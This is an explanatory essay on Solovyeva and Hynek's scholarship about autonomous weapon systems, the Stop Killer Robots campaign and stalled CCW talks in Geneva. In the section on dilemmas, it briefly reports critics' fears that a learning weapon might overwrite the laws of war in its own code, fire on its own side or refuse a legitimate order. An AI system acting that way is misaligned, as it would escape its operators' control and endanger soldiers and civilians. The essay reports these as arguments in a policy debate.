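# Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek on arms-control options for military AI

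## The two authors, the weapons they study and the arguments on each side

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed for a ban over the same period. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek, security scholars who wrote together at Charles University in Prague, have studied since 2018 why there is no ban and how else states might regulate the weapons. Their field is arms control, the study of binding or voluntary agreements by which states limit the weapons they build and use.

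### The authors and their joint work

Solovyeva now publishes as Angelika Suchanová. She is an assistant professor and deputy head of the Department of Security Studies at Charles University. Her staff page, *Mgr. Angelika Suchanová, Ph.D*, lists her subjects as arms control, autonomous weapons, nuclear deterrence and Russia's approach to military technology. Hynek is a professor in the same department. He completed a doctorate in international security at the University of Bradford in 2007, according to *Profil autora*, an author's note in the Czech military journal Vojenské rozhledy.

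Solovyeva and Hynek's first joint article on the subject, *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2018), sorted the arguments for and against autonomous weapon systems (AWS) into six dilemmas. Solovyeva was still a doctoral student when it came out. Their 2020 book, *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament*, compared "killer robots" with older cases such as landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and nuclear weapons. It traced how power works through public argument, political structures and the actors themselves. *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* (2021) applied the same method to AWS alone. Routledge published their *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, with a 2023 copyright date. Its first part covers AI's place in the transformation of warfare and includes a chapter on the United States, Russia and China. The second part covers the dilemmas,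 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the politics of regulation.

The article most relevant to a ban, *When stigmatization does not work*, went online in January 2023. In it, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) attribute the Campaign's lack of success to over-securitization, their term for making a problem appear far more urgent than an expert debate would suggest. Solovyeva's publication list at Charles University shows no later joint work on these weapons, so their evidence stops at about the end of 2022.

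### The treaty, the expert group and the Campaign

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States join the protocols separately. In July 2023, by UNODA's count, 126 states belonged to the convention but only 97 to the protocol on explosive remnants.

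CCW members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol. They have nevertheless agreed a preventive ban once, in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Article 8 of the convention also offers a partial way around the consensus rule. Any member may propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees (currently 65 states), a negotiating conference follows, open to non-members too. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route to states in case consensus failed.

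The members first discussed AWS in informal meetings of experts, under a mandate that dates to 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Since 2017 they have discussed it in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. The group's most recent mandate, in the official text from UNODA (2025), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording applied the consensus rule to the draft itself and left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration. The mandate ended in 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the convention's 128 parties failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

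Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, according to its *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). The Campaign launched publicly the following year and demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' current demand, set out in its August 2026 paper, is for a legally binding instrument, to be negotiated within one year, that would secure meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit anti-personnel systems outright. The prohibition would cover weapons that use sensors to target people.

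### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the broad definition, an AWS is a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. This matches the wording the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and covers a good deal of older hardware. Solovyeva and Hynek use a narrower definition, in which an AWS can "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it, and carry out the attack without a human interface. They put both verbs in quotation marks because they think the behaviour of even a learning machine originates with the people who wrote and trained its software.

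They reach this definition by placing weapons on two scales. The first measures how much of the "kill chain" (detecting, tracking and engaging a target) a weapon completes alone. At the low end, it only supports a human operator, for instance by navigating. Further along, it can engage objects such as radars or incoming missiles, which they call non-lethal engagement, and at the high end it can engage people. The second scale measures how complex the autonomous function is. At the low end, the weapon follows a preset script, which may be computer code or a simple mechanism. At the high end, it uses AI to read its surroundings, adapt and learn from experience.

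An anti-personnel landmine is at the lethal end of the kill-chain scale, since it kills with no operator present, but at the very bottom of the complexity scale. All it does is explode under pressure, in a place a person chose.

Israel's Harpy drone loiters for hours, detects a radar signal, locks on and destroys the emitter by crashing into it. Human Rights Watch has described it as a precursor of autonomous weapons systems. Solovyeva and Hynek still class it as scripted, because people set its target area and parameters beforehand, and as non-lethal by their definition, because its designers meant it to hit radars.

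South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun for the demilitarized zone, comes closer because it classifies people as targets. Some accounts describe voice recognition that lets a person with the right access code pass. Others describe motion detectors and thermal imaging that lock on to anything of human size. Nobody may enter the zone, so the gun hardly needs to tell a soldier from a civilian. Operators watch through cameras and can leave the autonomous mode off. Solovyeva and Hynek regard the gun as the most significant precursor, a lethal weapon that still follows preprogrammed rules.

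Solovyeva and Hynek's leading example of a weapon at the far end of both scales is the fire-control module from Russia's Kalashnikov Group. According to the manufacturer's publicity, a person still switches the module on, but it will then use neural networks to scan an area, distinguish people from machines, rank the targets, work out how many shots each one needs and open fire, while avoiding unarmed people. It is also supposed to learn as it operates. Solovyeva and Hynek put the Turkish Kargu-2 attack drone in the same category. They treat the reports with caution because a maker may exaggerate what a weapon can do in order to sell it, or understate it to avoid criticism.

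Under the same scheme, using AI and being an autonomous weapon are different properties. The American F-35 fighter uses algorithms to merge data from many sensors into one picture, but the pilot still decides whether to fire. Russia's Bylina electronic-warfare system automates much more of the kill chain. Its designers intend it to find enemy radars and radio stations, choose how to suppress them and give orders to jamming stations without human intervention, but its targets are signals. Landmines kill people without any AI. A race to put AI into armed forces therefore need not be a race for AWS, and a treaty on "military AI" would cover the F-35's data-merging software but leave out many weapons that kill unattended.

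How many autonomous weapons already exist depends on how they are defined. The Campaign's 2021 definition covers systems in which sensor processing, rather than an immediate human command, determines what the weapon attacks, when and where. The Harpy meets this definition but not Solovyeva and Hynek's. In 2018 Russia proposed a far narrower definition of fully autonomous weapons, limited to those that work without any operator involvement. Solovyeva and Hynek think that the leading developers exploit the gap between such definitions and the weapons under development. A ban on Russia's terms would restrict little, since in the open evidence the two authors reviewed, a human keeps at least a supervising role. In 2025 Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, still found it "surprisingly unclear" which technologies people mean by AWS.

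In 2018 the authors wrote that fully autonomous robot weapons "do not yet exist"; by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots reported that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, although the Campaign counts more systems under that name than the authors do.

### The six dilemmas

The 2018 article consists largely of other people's arguments. Solovyeva and Hynek quote hundreds of them and pair each claim with its reply. They state that they do not aim to take sides, but they are more neutral about the arguments than about the people who make them. In the concluding pages, they complain of "alarmist" language and of participants who lack detailed knowledge of the weapons. They also do not rank the claims by strength, so a fear of superintelligent robots appears next to an ordinary worry about software bugs.

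Predictability is the first dilemma, and several of the others depend on it. Programmers who give a weapon fixed rules cannot foresee everything that will happen in battle. The software may fail to pick out the relevant information, or its internal model may no longer match the scene because of dust, darkness or an explosion. If programmers let the weapon learn instead, it changes its own rules during operation, and nobody can say with reasonable certainty what it will learn. Critics fear that such a weapon might eventually overwrite the laws of war in its own code.

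A robot's program may contain millions of lines of code, written by teams in which no one person knows the whole program. Hackers can exploit its bugs, perhaps to turn the weapon on its owners. A machine decides in nanoseconds, while a human needs hundreds of milliseconds at best, which leaves little time to intervene. The roboticist Noel Sharkey considers it scientifically impossible to predict what will happen when two hostile systems meet, each running software unknown to the other side.

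Defenders of AWS answer that these risks are not new. Weapons have malfunctioned since the catapult, militants have hacked Predator drones, and soldiers under stress are unpredictable too. They also deny that a machine can be wholly independent. The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that a computer only runs its software, so any choice it appears to make is one its developers made earlier. This argument helps to settle who is responsible for the weapon, but it is much less useful for predicting what the weapon will do, because a developer can write a learning algorithm and still be unable to foresee how it will behave somewhere it hasn't been tested.

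The second dilemma, which Solovyeva and Hynek call the dehumanization of lethal decision-making, concerns the replacement of soldiers by machines. Opponents argue that compassion, guilt and an inborn reluctance to kill restrain soldiers, that interpreting the law of war requires human judgement, and that a person can refuse an illegal order. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others reply that humans have a dismal record in battle because fear, exhaustion and the desire for revenge lead to atrocities. They argue that a machine has none of these and could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Each side compares its preferred combatant at its best with the other at its worst, and only evidence of how soldiers and machines actually perform could settle the dispute.

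A related dilemma concerns the victim. When software kills, somebody has decided in advance and in general terms who may die, and nobody considers the particular person in front of the weapon. Opponents see this as an offence to human dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes. Supporters reply that artillery and landmines already kill impersonally, and that death by machine gun is not dignified either. They add that if AWS aim more accurately, fewer people will die.

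The fourth dilemma is about soldiers who fight alongside robots. Governments may start a war expecting robots to finish it, then have to send people when the robots fail. A robot can cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, so commanders may risk lives to recover one. It may fire on its own side, or its programming may lead it to refuse a legitimate order. Squad members may also stop trusting one another because they know the robot is recording them. On the other side of the argument, the main reason for building unmanned systems is to keep soldiers out of danger. Defenders also expect less psychological trauma and fewer accidents caused by tired or frightened troops.

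The fifth dilemma, strategy, concerns the conduct of whole wars rather than single battles. Opponents fear that commanders could lose control over how a war starts, escalates and ends. Political aims shift during a war and are hard to measure, and machines handle quantifiable goals better. If one country had AWS, every other country would have a strong incentive to acquire them. Because the technology needs no rare materials and has civilian uses, a 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers warned of "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists and criminal cartels could also obtain the technology.

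If two countries' defensive systems react to each other faster than people can follow, they may start a war that neither government chose. A government with only moments to judge whether an attack is under way also has a reason to strike first. An enemy with no robots of its own may turn to terrorism against civilians because it cannot hurt an army of machines.

Defenders of AWS assume that the weapons will supplement human forces and that people will still set the strategy. They argue that leaders might control their forces better in a crisis, because machines follow their programming while soldiers sometimes deviate from orders. One soldier could direct a large robot attack. AWS also do not need a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam and which slows a remotely piloted weapon's response. This advantage may matter most for arms control, because a state gives it up if it agrees to keep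 a human operator in every decision to fire. The more hopeful defenders imagine that wars fought only by robots would be so costly and pointless that states would stop fighting them.

Both camps accept that AWS would reduce the deploying side's casualties, but they draw opposite conclusions. Opponents argue that the prospect of losing soldiers helps keep governments from going to war, and that a public that suffers no losses will lose interest. Solovyeva and Hynek's list of the defenders' arguments counts the removal of "democratic resistance" to a necessary deployment as a benefit. The two sides disagree about whether governments would use force wisely if it became easier to use.

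The sixth dilemma is legal. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with UN permission, and opponents think that weapons which make war easier to wage will erode that rule. Within a war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military aim. Both duties require judgement. The law has no clear definition of a civilian, some fighters pose as civilians, and a soldier who is wounded or has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons before using them, and a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is hard to certify. Outside inspection would not help much, because an AWS and a remotely controlled weapon can look identical, and a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspector's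 visit.

Another objection is the "responsibility gap". If an AWS kills unlawfully, the designer, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the field commander and the head of state could all be blamed, and each can blame another. Punishing the robot makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and other robots would not learn from the example. Networks and swarms make responsibility even harder to assign, because legal responsibility is based on identifying one agent behind each effect.

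Defenders reply that lawfulness depends on how a force uses a weapon in a particular case. They argue that autonomy does not itself breach the rule against unnecessary suffering, which concerns what a weapon does to the body, not who fired it. They add that telling civilians from combatants is no easier in an air strike or a long-range attack, and that a well-programmed machine might respect the law more reliably than soldiers do. They also hold that a human always launches the weapon and is responsible for it. Opponents have already objected that commanders might be punished for the acts of machines they barely controlled.

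## The campaign for a preventive ban and why they think it has not succeeded

In 2022, ten years after its founding, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had almost two hundred member organisations. More than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates had backed it, and both the UN Secretary-General and the European Parliament had called for a prohibition. States had still not agreed a treaty, and in *When stigmatization does not work* Solovyeva and Hynek try to explain why. The Campaign relied on stigmatization, which means making a weapon seem morally unacceptable so that states give it up. Earlier campaigners had used this method successfully against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and in 2019 the Campaign reported that a stigma was already forming around weapons without meaningful human control. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that for a weapon as complicated as an autonomous weapons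 system, even a strong stigma does not lead to a ban and may hinder one.

Solovyeva and Hynek say they do not oppose a ban on lethal machine autonomy or question the Campaign's ethical goals. They also acknowledge that campaigners faced a hard choice. A swift preventive ban probably required a simple message about danger, and a campaign that weighed every technical point would have lost its sense of urgency.

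### Over-securitization

Solovyeva and Hynek start from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s. To securitize an issue is to present it as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts that the threat justifies going beyond ordinary politics. For AWS, the Campaign presents the threat to an audience of governments and the public, and calls for a preventive ban as the emergency measure.

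Buzan and his colleagues also described under-securitization, in which political actors ignore a major source of danger because it suits them. The issue then gets less attention than its known causes and effects would suggest. Solovyeva and Hynek reverse this idea to describe over-securitization, in which actors "manipulate knowledge about the problem" to exaggerate its urgency, though not always intentionally.

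The definition requires a neutral expert debate to compare claims against, and Solovyeva and Hynek have trouble supplying one. They concede that such a debate may not produce a consensus, and they regard experts who engage directly in advocacy as "unavoidably biased". Yet if thousands of AI researchers sign a letter warning of a danger, that is some evidence of what experts think. Discounting their opinion because they signed makes it very hard to test whether the Campaign exaggerated.

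### Hybridization

Solovyeva and Hynek use "hybridization" to describe how campaigners, experts, officials, media and the public merge into a single advocate with many voices. It happens when people who have heard the message begin to spread it themselves. When Solovyeva and Hynek wrote, 4,502 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 open letter from their field. Leaders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies signed another letter in 2017. By 2022, 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals had pledged to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Activists also did the work of experts. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, for example, reviewed existing weapons and used legal analysis to support a ban.

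Solovyeva and Hynek list 29 states, counting the Holy See and Palestine, that called for a ban between 2013 and 2019. They list China separately because its 2018 call covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Some governments that did not support a ban still repeated the warnings. The Czech Republic, for example, spoke in 2014 of "a serious threat for civilians". Campaigners also cited opinion polls as support for their position. In an Ipsos survey of December 2018, 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed killer robots, and another survey in 28 countries two years later again found more than three in five opposed.

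According to Solovyeva and Hynek, this growth caused the Campaign to lose control of its message. They find three basic confusions in the statements of its members and allies.

Organisations disagreed about what counts as a killer robot. Human Rights Watch applied the term to weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which would include the Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars. Amnesty International's definition required human targets, so it was unclear whether the term covered weapons that do not target people.

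Campaigners also disagreed about whether such weapons already existed. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots "do not yet exist", while the website Stop Autonomous Weapons said that weapons able to select and kill people on their own were already here. It was therefore unclear whether a ban could still be preventive.

The role of AI was just as uncertain. The BBC reported in 2019 that scientists wanted a ban on weapons "controlled by artificial intelligence". PAX's definition referred to "sensors and/or artificial intelligence", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that an autonomous weapon system need not contain AI. Ecuador told the UN in 2020 it was worried about the "militarization" of AI, which is a much wider subject.

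Solovyeva and Hynek think that opponents of a ban benefited from these confusions, and they quote Russian and Chinese statements from 2017 and 2018 that the weapons had no working examples or no agreed definition. The confusions are real, but some of the evidence for them is weak. Solovyeva and Hynek treat newspapers, officials, academics and campaigners as a single advocate, so they count a BBC reporter's sentence as evidence of the Campaign's inconsistency. One of their quotations about AI comes from a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, published five years before the Campaign existed. They also say that the Campaign's own definition became more sophisticated over time and that the 2021 version was much closer to reality.

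### Grafting

Grafting means attaching a new cause to existing norms, fears or images. Solovyeva and Hynek take the term from the political scientist Richard Price, who used it in 1998 to explain how landmine campaigners built on the taboo against chemical weapons. Price's example stayed within weapons law. With autonomous weapon systems, Solovyeva and Hynek find what they call diagonal grafting, in which a proposal about weapons law is attached to popular culture.

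Solovyeva and Hynek's main example is *The Terminator*, a film in which a computer network becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. News reports about autonomous weapons systems often carried pictures of similar humanoid robots. Campaigners tried to stop this. The Campaign's 2013 launch statement quoted Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots were not self-willed "Terminator"-style machines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supported the Campaign, said he had tried to persuade journalists to drop the picture and had "failed miserably". But the coalition itself had chosen the name "killer robots", and Amnesty International wrote in 2015 that such weapons would not be science fiction for long.

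In April 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, used the imagery against the campaigners. He said they had built their message around Skynet because it provoked an emotional reaction. If that was what they meant by killer robots, he asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" But he denied that the world was on a slippery slope to Skynet. Ford could therefore share the public's horror of killer robots without accepting any limit on the weapons the United States might build. This is Solovyeva and Hynek's clearest case of the stigma helping opponents of a ban, although Ford blamed activists for imagery that some of them had tried to remove. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest that distortion happened in two stages, with the Campaign simplifying the weapons and the media then simplifying the Campaign, but they leave this idea for further research.

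Campaigners also tied their cause to wider fears about AI, while Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning that it could threaten humanity. This made it easy for governments to respond by citing AI's benefits. In 2018, the United States pointed to driverless cars, better medical diagnosis and more accurate strikes, and China said that AI had greatly advanced human progress. The 2017 video *Slaughterbots* presented swarms of small drones as weapons of mass destruction. Solovyeva and Hynek object that many people expect military and even humanitarian benefits from AWS, which makes the comparison with weapons of mass destruction hard to sustain.

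Solovyeva and Hynek are less convincing on racial and gender bias. Campaigners warn that an autonomous weapon system might select targets by ethnicity or sex, and the authors answer that biased algorithms reflect human decisions and that AI may even reduce bias. This explains where the bias comes from, but it does not help anyone the weapon wrongly identifies as a combatant.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

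Solovyeva and Hynek say that states concluded each of the earlier bans in "much less than a decade". The political scientists Rosert and Sauer trace two of these histories in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, and states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland decided to seek a ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC took up the issue in 1989, and states adopted the protocol in October 1995, so the process took six or nine years depending on the starting point. Campaigners against cluster munitions formed a coalition in 2003, and states adopted a convention in 2008. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is now in its fifteenth year.

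Solovyeva and Hynek think the laser ban succeeded because it dealt with a specific weapon and a single, well-defined harm, permanent blindness. Rosert and Sauer make a similar point about landmines, whose victims lost limbs. AWS cause no characteristic injury, because almost any weapon can operate autonomously, and the wounds it causes look the same as when it is operated remotely.

Yet the harm done by landmines was not obvious to governments until campaigners made it so. Rosert and Sauer recount that, for most of the weapon's history, armies regarded mines as lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners gathered data from field hospitals, showed photographs of survivors and disputed the mines' military value in published studies. They also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, brought in more than a thousand organisations and had the help of Princess Diana. The campaign succeeded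 using what Solovyeva and Hynek call grafting and hybridization.

Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that many successful campaigns have involved a wide range of actors. But they argue that the same techniques have a different effect with AWS, because these weapons are unusually hard to define and closely tied to science fiction. They therefore attribute the Campaign's lack of success mostly to the nature of the weapon rather than to the Campaign's size or tone.

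Solovyeva and Hynek came to a similar conclusion about small arms. *The Paradox of Success* (2022), published a year before the AWS article, examines the UN Programme of Action on small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty. They found that human rights had become prominent in the control of these weapons while the arms industry had gained stronger political and legal protection. They concluded that for a category "defying stigmatization", a less ambitious treaty centred on human rights may work better than complete disarmament. They say that their reasons differ in the two cases. Small arms are easy to define, and people don't confuse them with fictional weapons like the Terminator. But governments find both small arms and AWS useful, which suggests that usefulness may limit stigmatization even where the message is clear.

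### Whether the message or the weapon's value prevented a ban

Solovyeva and Hynek use discourse analysis. They collected statements by the Campaign and its allies, grouped those that made similar claims, and looked for contradictions among the statements and between the statements and the weapons under development. They describe the selection as representative but not exhaustive. This method can show that the message was inconsistent and that officials exploited the inconsistencies, but not that the same officials would have accepted a ban if the message had been precise. Showing that would require evidence from inside governments or a comparison of states that had heard different versions of the message. Solovyeva and Hynek partly recognise the problem, since they discuss counter-arguments like China's "regardless of their real motivation".

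There is a little evidence on how much the wording matters to the public. In a US survey described on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, 500 people answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". The choice of words made almost no difference, and a majority opposed the weapons either way. This suggests that the emotive name neither gained the Campaign much public support nor put people off. The survey did not measure diplomats' reactions, which matter most for Solovyeva and Hynek's argument.

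The main rival explanation is the military value of autonomy. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that states could give up blinding lasers with little loss because the weapon had only a niche use, and that they could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other arms. By contrast, the advantages of autonomy, such as speed and not needing a radio link, apply across a whole force. Sauer adds that states were then abandoning existing agreements, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which he calls an "arms control winter".

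Sauer also denies that the lack of a shared definition explains the stalemate. He thinks trying to define a separate class of weapons was a mistake from the start, and that some governments found an excuse for delay in the confusion over definitions that Solovyeva and Hynek describe. He agrees with them that autonomy is an unusually difficult subject for diplomats, but he thinks the difficulty lies in deciding how much control people must keep over each kind of attack.

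The Campaign knew about the military interest early on. Wareham (2018), then its coordinator, wrote that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom were still investing in increasingly autonomous weapons.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), written by an opponent of a ban, sets out the military case. It argues that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, so anyone who asks Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a potentially decisive technology must offer a very good reason. One example is unmanned fighters that attack only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where there would be no civilians to hit. This argument does not depend on a misunderstanding of what AWS are, so a more precise campaign would still have to answer it.

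Military value cannot be the whole explanation either. China, India and Russia stayed out of the landmine negotiations, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Other states made the treaty anyway. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that after a few states blocked progress on landmines and cluster munitions in the CCW, small and middle powers made progress outside it with the support of civil society. Opposition from the leading military powers can explain why the CCW has produced no ban on AWS, but not why willing states have not agreed on a ban among themselves.

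Rosert and Sauer point to a lack of leadership. Canada led the landmine process and Norway the one on cluster munitions, but as of 2020 both had said relatively little about AWS. Only 25 states had backed the declaration that preceded the cluster munitions talks, so the number of supporters was not the only problem. Those 25 included several European middle powers, while Austria was the only EU member among the states calling for a ban on AWS. If the Campaign's message did do damage, it most likely did so among governments like Canada's and Norway's, which had led earlier bans and might have led this one. Solovyeva and Hynek do not examine why such governments held back.

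### Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis and the Campaign's current demands

Rosert and Sauer also criticise the Campaign's strategy, though they are much closer to the Campaign. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of its founding members. They think that the Campaign copied earlier successes without allowing for the differences between autonomy and a physical object such as a mine. Like Solovyeva and Hynek, they think the phrase "killer robots" has both advantages and drawbacks. Solovyeva and Hynek complain that campaigners made the problem look too urgent, whereas Rosert and Sauer fear that a science-fiction name makes it look futuristic, and so less urgent than it is.

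Solovyeva and Hynek recommend three changes to the campaign. Campaigners should put less weight on the claim that AWS cannot tell civilians from combatants, because better technology may prove it wrong, and more on the claim that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. They should ask states for a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control over weapons, which avoids having to list every machine a ban would cover. And they should push for the CCW to decide by majority vote instead of consensus, because they do not yet have enough support to succeed elsewhere.

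*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* disputes the appeal to dignity, contending that nobody has explained how an attack that complies with the laws of war violates an enemy soldier's dignity. Rosert and Sauer also expect the dignity argument to provoke a stronger, more visceral public reaction, but Solovyeva and Hynek think that kind of success can backfire. In response to the Campaign's difficulties, Rosert and Sauer want a better-designed campaign for binding law, while Solovyeva and Hynek suggest that an expert debate with more modest aims may suit the weapons better.

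The Campaign's demands have since come close to what Rosert and Sauer proposed. It had already included a positive obligation in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, which casts some doubt on Solovyeva and Hynek's statement that its message had not substantially altered. In *Less autonomy. More humanity*, published in 2025, Stop Killer Robots called for new international law "to ensure human control in the use of force" and objected to technology that reduces people to labels or objects. The coalition then had more than 300 member organisations. Its August 2026 demands are similar, with human control as the general rule, a ban on anti-personnel systems and a majority vote as the fallback.

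If the original demand for a blanket ban had been the main obstacle, these changes should have made agreement easier, but CCW members still could not agree on a negotiating mandate that November. The comparison is imperfect because the coalition still uses the name "killer robots" and, by its own account, autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield in the meantime. Even so, the outcome fits Sauer's explanation, that states value the weapons too highly to give them up, better than it fits over-securitization.

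## The United Nations talks in Geneva and the states that resist new rules

Governments that want to avoid new commitments on autonomous weapons have a strong position in Geneva, because any CCW member can block a text that all the others accept. Since 2014, members have agreed on a list of principles, a series of mandates for more talks and, provisionally, parts of a draft, but not on any new binding rule.

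### From expert meetings to a draft text

CCW members first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which produced reports for the members' own meetings. According to Digital Watch, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at the Fifth Review Conference in 2016 to continue the work. Its participants are called experts but speak for their governments.

The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. States confirmed that the law of war applies in full to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also review new weapons for legality and consider the risks of hacking and of theft by terrorists. The 2019 addition covers how people and machines interact, but it leaves open how much control people must keep. Two other principles deal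 with problems that Solovyeva and Hynek later wrote about. States should not treat the technology as if it were a person, and new measures should not hold back its peaceful uses. Every major military power could accept the list, since it mostly restates existing duties and prohibits no weapon.

Later mandates changed by a few words at a time. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to GGE on LAWS (2022) (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Members agreed on the next major mandate, to formulate elements of an instrument, at a meeting on 15 to 17 November 2023, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes this as the group's first three-year mandate.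 Members wanted a report by the end of 2026 and preferably a year earlier, but the group needed the full three years.

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile opened a second track in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough and states outside the CCW can take part. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it approved consultations in New York by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both resolutions. The majorities were large, but a government risks very little by voting for more discussion, and Assembly resolutions are not binding. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres also called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

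Procedure took up more and more of the effort in Geneva. The CCW members' 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft final report, in which they scheduled two more GGE sessions and a Seventh Review Conference for 16 to 20 November 2026.

### How resisting states used the missing definition

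Solovyeva and Hynek quote four statements that governments submitted to the GGE in 2017 and 2018. Russia argued in 2017 that the lack of working samples of autonomous weapons "remains the main problem". It acknowledged that states had banned weapons preventively before, but said this was no reason to do so again, because autonomous weapons were a far wider and more complex class, understood only approximately. The definition it proposed in 2018 covered only weapons that work "without any participation of an operator".

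Together, the two positions leave almost nothing to regulate. A government that asks for working samples and counts only weapons that involve no operator at any stage can keep reporting that no such weapons exist.

Russia's wording would exclude most of the weapons that Solovyeva and Hynek use as examples, though they do not list which ones. People still switch on the Kalashnikov module, supervise the SGR-A1 and set the Harpy's target area. The crews of S-300 and Patriot air-defence batteries decide where to place them and when to let them fire automatically, and can override them at any time.

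The Turkish Kargu-2 is a harder case. News reports said that one of these drones had hunted down a person in March 2020 without being told to. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that the drone's operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link. The manufacturer, STM, denies that the drone can strike autonomously and says that a human stays in the loop. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that it is difficult to establish afterwards which mode a weapon was in. Even if the panel was right, somebody programmed and launched the drone, and Russia could call that participation.

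China also relied on the lack of an agreed definition in its 2018 paper. It argued that many countries believed such weapons did not exist, so states should first discuss their technical characteristics and then agree on a definition and scope. Until then, it said, there should be no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede AI technology. States can reasonably want to know what a treaty would cover before negotiating it, but under the consensus rule any state can also refuse to agree to a definition, so a government that insists on one first can postpone everything else indefinitely.

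The United States instead argued, in its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, that AI could make commanders more aware of civilians on the battlefield. It added that automated functions for identifying, tracking, selecting and engaging targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders. The United States was therefore defending weapon autonomy itself, and a more precise definition would not have addressed its argument.

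Later events also weaken the idea that the definition was the main obstacle. By December 2025 the GGE had provisionally agreed on a description. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the broad definition, and it is wider than Solovyeva and Hynek's because the target need not be a person. The agreement depended on consensus on the whole text, and Russia could still have returned to its own wording.

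Russia's other argument, the lack of working samples, had also weakened by 2026. Armed forces had used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel now opposed a treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. If confusion over the definition had been the real reason they resisted, their resistance should have weakened as the confusion lessened. Solovyeva and Hynek could still reply that governments lost the early years to that confusion, when the weapons were rarer and they had less to give up.

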